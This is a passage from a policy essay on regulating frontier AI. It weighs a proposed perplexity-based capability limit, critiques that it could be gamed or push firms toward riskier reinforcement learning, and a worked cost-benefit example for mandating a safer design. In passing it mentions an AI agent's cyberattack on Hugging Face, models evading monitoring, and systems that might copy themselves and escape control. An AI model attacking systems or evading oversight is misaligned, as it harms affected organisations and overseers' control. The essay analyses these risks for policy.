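The Accord doesn't favour any design, and auditors could check some things without any new science. For example, they could find out whether a company's monitoring was switched on. OpenAI's was not during the attack on Hugging Face. Neither the auditor nor the company yet knows whether such monitoring would catch a more capable model that was trying to avoid it.

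Some critics think this ignorance is a reason to have no official approval at all. When the administration was considering mandatory vetting of new models, Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, objected to the comparison with medicines. He argues that a drug's risks are limited and measurable because its chemical properties are fixed, while a language model can receive a nearly infinite range of inputs. In his view, if developers with full access to their own models cannot predict their failures, a government certificate offers "at most a false sense of security". He also expects the cost of approval to protect large companies from small ones.

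Lyons would rather rely on the companies' reputations and on lawsuits. But his argument about prediction applies to the companies too, because if developers cannot foresee how their models will fail, their superior knowledge is a poor substitute for regulation. Lawsuits do produce information case by case, as he says, but they do so after the harm. That is acceptable for a faulty chatbot but much less so for an engineered disease.

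### How a limit on perplexity would steer design

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a standard that seems not to depend on design. They want AI companies to agree on limits to their models' capabilities, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as hoping that a discussion of perplexity will contribute to the standards companies promised under the Accord.

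Suppose a model reads a passage of three tokens (words or pieces of words). Before each one, it gives a probability to every possible next token. These are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, with the calculation:

```
probabilities:   0.5    0.8    0.4

log-perplexity  =  −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.4) / 3   ≈  0.61
perplexity      =  e^0.61                            ≈  1.84
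```

On average, the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing between 1.84 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower scores. Researchers measure this after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They also call the log-perplexity at that point the pretraining loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's scores and proposed common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Companies would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

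In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, present such limits as a way to keep superintelligence under human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

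Pretraining loss has one big advantage over a count of operations, because it reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. It also does not refer to agents, written reasoning or the structure of the network. A limit based on it would still affect which systems companies build, because pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, though he supports shared measures.

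His figures come from OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a worse score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan expects companies under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments where models practise tasks for reward, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

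This stage of training taught models to persist at long tasks, so the limit would push companies towards building more persistent agents rather than better predictors. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was little better by this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, though changes in how the models divide text may distort the comparison. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much beyond GPT-4's score, they could have kept the agreement while turning chatbots into agents. Scientist AI, as a pure predictor, would probably reach the limit sooner than an equally useful agent.

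The limit might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared downloadable models with the same perplexity and found that newer ones were more capable. Their ability rose about 52% as fast as that of the best downloadable models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true at the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would be, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would have more reason to improve everything else. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Kaplan's worries, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

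Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If a second model found the passage above just as hard to predict but divided it into six tokens, its log-perplexity would be about 0.31 instead of 0.61. It would look much closer to any limit without predicting the passage any better. Anthropic therefore has a self-interested reason to dislike the measure, though anyone can check Kaplan's argument about reinforcement learning against OpenAI's published scores. Measuring log-perplexity per character instead of per token would remove the distortion caused by different token counts.

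Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Kaplan thinks a company could change its training to worsen the score without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same criticism in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Their example is a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so predicts ordinary text badly wherever a Z appears. They still think the limit would be good, and harder to manipulate than a promise to write a viable safety case, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

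Kaplan would keep perplexity as a measure and add three others: the model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Together these would steer companies' design choices much less than perplexity alone. But they would be harder to check than a single number, because they depend on tests that don't yet work well. METR's reviewers, for example, doubted that current methods could measure a model's ability to evade monitoring.

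### When a rule may name a technology

If neutral measures also steer design, a legislature might as well consider naming the design it wants. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, think this is justified only as a last resort, when three conditions hold together:

1. Neutral rules are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
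2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the existence and configuration of the technology.
3. The benefits of the specific rule outweigh its harms.

Wang and colleagues take a warning from European law on genetically modified crops. The law covered crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed companies turned instead to mutagenesis, which fell outside the rules and uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. It could produce similar commercial traits, with risks that may be as large or larger. Wang and colleagues use the legal scholar Dan Burk's term "perverse innovations" for products that obey the text of a rule but defeat its purpose. Companies that responded to a perplexity limit with more reinforcement learning would be doing something similar.

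The conditions are stricter than they might seem. Suppose a legislature wanted to require that every AI system on an electricity grid be a pure forecaster. Blackouts are easy to count, a regulator can fine the company responsible, and power usually returns, so a neutral rule is practical for ordinary blackouts and the proposal fails the first condition. A similar requirement for systems that might copy themselves and escape control would meet that condition, because a fine would come too late.

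The second condition is harder to satisfy for such a system. The Hugging Face break-in is decent evidence that a loop, permissions and training for persistence can together lead to cyberattacks, and it would support a rule about where companies may run such systems. It is much weaker evidence that a differently built network would have behaved well with the same loop and permissions. Regulators would need stronger evidence of that to justify a rule favouring the network.

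### An illustrative decision

The third condition requires a comparison of costs and benefits, and some arithmetic can at least show which facts matter most to it. This example is illustrative, and none of its numbers are estimates. An agency is deciding whether to mandate a design that may be safer. It should do so if

```
s × [ p × b  −  (1 − p) × d ]   >   c
```

Here *p* is the chance that the design is safer. The mandate averts harm *b* if the design is safer and adds harm *d* if it isn't, perhaps because companies gave up other precautions or because every system now has the same flaw. Both effects depend on *s*, the share of systems that actually comply rather than just having the right certificate. Companies and taxpayers pay the cost *c* either way.

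Let *b* be 100, *d* be 40 and *c* be 15. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest chance of being right that would justify the mandate:

```
p  >  (c/s + d) / (b + d)
```

| Real compliance (s) | Mandate if p is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.71 |
| 15% | 1.00 |

If half of all systems comply, the agency should act when the design is more likely than not to be safer. If a quarter comply, it needs to be about 71% sure. If only 15% comply, it would have to be certain just to break even.

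An agency in this position may be working on the wrong question. Experts could argue for years about whether *p* is 0.5 or 0.7. If the agency meanwhile raised compliance from a quarter to a half, by inspecting installed systems or making buyers check a register, a *p* only slightly above 0.5 would be enough. The agency knows how to do such things, but nobody knows how to settle the scientific dispute by a given date.

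The formula favors the mandate in one respect, because it assumes that companies that don't comply carry on as before, which the seed companies did not do. If companies avoid the rule by switching to a more dangerous design, the agency should subtract that harm too. If enough companies do this, no value of *p* will make up for it.

The agency could also pay for research before it decides. Suppose *p* and *s* are both 0.5, so that the mandate breaks even. Half the time, a perfect test would show that the design is safer, and the mandate would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35. Otherwise the agency would do nothing. The test is therefore worth 17.5 on average, before accounting for delay. If the mandate would have lasted ten years and the test takes two of them, the test's value falls to 14.

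The agency should be less willing to wait if it is already fairly confident. At *p* = 0.7, an immediate mandate is worth 14. Waiting two years for a perfect test would bring an average of 19.6, which is better, but waiting five years would bring only about 12.3.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose the test, like the audit imagined earlier for ordinary models, catches 60% of unsafe designs and never raises a false alarm. If *p* is still 0.5, a design has a 70% chance of passing, and one that passes has about a 71% chance of being safe. The mandate is then worth 15, so the test is worth 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, compared with 17.5 for a perfect test. A test that catches nothing is worth nothing, however thorough it looks. An agency that doesn't know the catch rate can't tell which of these cases it is in, and METR's reviewers lacked confidence in Anthropic's methods for much the same reason.

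### Irreversible harm and lock-in

So far the example has treated harm as if it could be added up and compared with money. An irreversible accident is different, because nobody can learn from it and try again. Suppose such an accident counts as 1,000 on the same scale, and that the design, if safe, would prevent it wherever companies comply. With *p* and *s* at 0.5, the mandate reduces the expected harm from the accident by a quarter. If the accident has a 2% chance of happening during the two years of testing, waiting adds another 5 to the expected harm, and the test is still worth doing. If the chance is 10%, waiting adds 25, and the agency should act at once.

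This is the best argument for acting before the evidence is in, but it makes the decision depend on the figure that experts dispute most. It can also count against a mandate. If the mandated design has a hidden flaw, every system that complies will share it, and the mandate itself might cause the irreversible accident. If a country used several designs, they would at least be unlikely to all fail at once.

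Lock-in is the main argument for waiting. The US Navy chose water-cooled reactors for its submarines around 1950, and electricity companies then built larger versions because people already knew how to make them. By the time anyone could compare them fairly with other kinds, water-cooled reactors had many more years of experience and investment behind them. Mandating an AI design would have a similar effect on engineers, suppliers and inspectors. Unlike ARIA's funding of gatekeepers, it would also stop the agency from learning how the rejected designs would have performed.

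A rule that expires after a few years unless the legislature renews it would reduce lock-in and make a mistake easier to correct. A rule that covers only new systems in a few kinds of installation would also reduce lock-in. But companies are less likely to rebuild their products for a rule that they expect to disappear, and American chemical plants found that they did not have to make such changes. If an expiry date cut real compliance from a half to a quarter, the agency would need to be 71% sure of the design, instead of 50%, to justify the rule.
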